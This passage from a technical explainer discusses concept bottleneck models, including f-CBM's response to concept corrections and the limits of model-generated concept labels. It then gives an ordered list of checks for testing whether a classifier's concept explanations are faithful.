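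Moreau and colleagues then replaced predicted concept scores with the label values on the news data. f-CBM was the only model whose accuracy kept improving as they corrected more concepts. Label-free CBM's accuracy barely improved, which they attribute to its inaccurate concept scores. A mismatch in scale may contribute here too. The cos cubed loss standardises scores before comparing them, so a unit's raw scores can be ten times larger than its labels even when they follow the labels perfectly. Inserting a label value would then give the final layer a number on the wrong scale.

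The main weakness of f-CBM's evidence is that its concept labels come from models rather than human judgement. On the news data, they are similarity scores from CLIP and a text encoder. If CLIP's "yellow belly" score already identifies goldfinches, the label contains that class information, and the leakage loss lets the model keep it. The CUB experiment also used human attributes to train the labeller and to write a text description of each bird, which the model received with the photograph. The result on birds therefore doesn't carry over to a label-free classifier that sees only an image.

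### An order for the checks

The checks that need no human concept labels are a sensible place to start, because a model that fails them may not be worth the effort of labelling.

1. **Random words.** Run the random-word control with the same list length and NEC. No human labels needed.
2. **Removal.** Delete the concepts named in each explanation, then the same number of random ones. If the effects are similar, the explanation leaves out too much of the decision. No human labels needed.
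3. **Stability.** Retrain on the same list, then on a list with some synonyms, and compare the top concepts. Retraining on the same list shows how much they change by chance. Repeat with slightly altered images and no retraining. No human labels needed.
4. **Domain shift.** If the concepts come from another dataset, train a classifier to tell the two sets of images apart. No new human labels needed.
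5. **Concept accuracy and error patterns.** Have people label a sample of images for the concepts that appear most often in explanations, without telling them the model's scores. Include images of the right class with the named part hidden. If the model finds 80 of 100 true cases of a concept, the standard error of that 80% is four points, so rare concepts need a targeted sample. Then correlate the errors of the surrogate labels with the backbone's features. Human labels needed.
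6. **Corrections.** Choose the values for "present" and "absent" before looking at the results, for example the average scores of labelled images with and without the concept. Apply correct and deliberately wrong values to images that played no part in choosing them. The labels from the previous step are enough if some are set aside.
7. **The fixed rule.** Where experts can state how concepts determine the class, replace the final layer with their rule, after putting all the concept scores on a common scale. This needs the rule and human labels to set the scale. On synthetic data, the generator supplies both.
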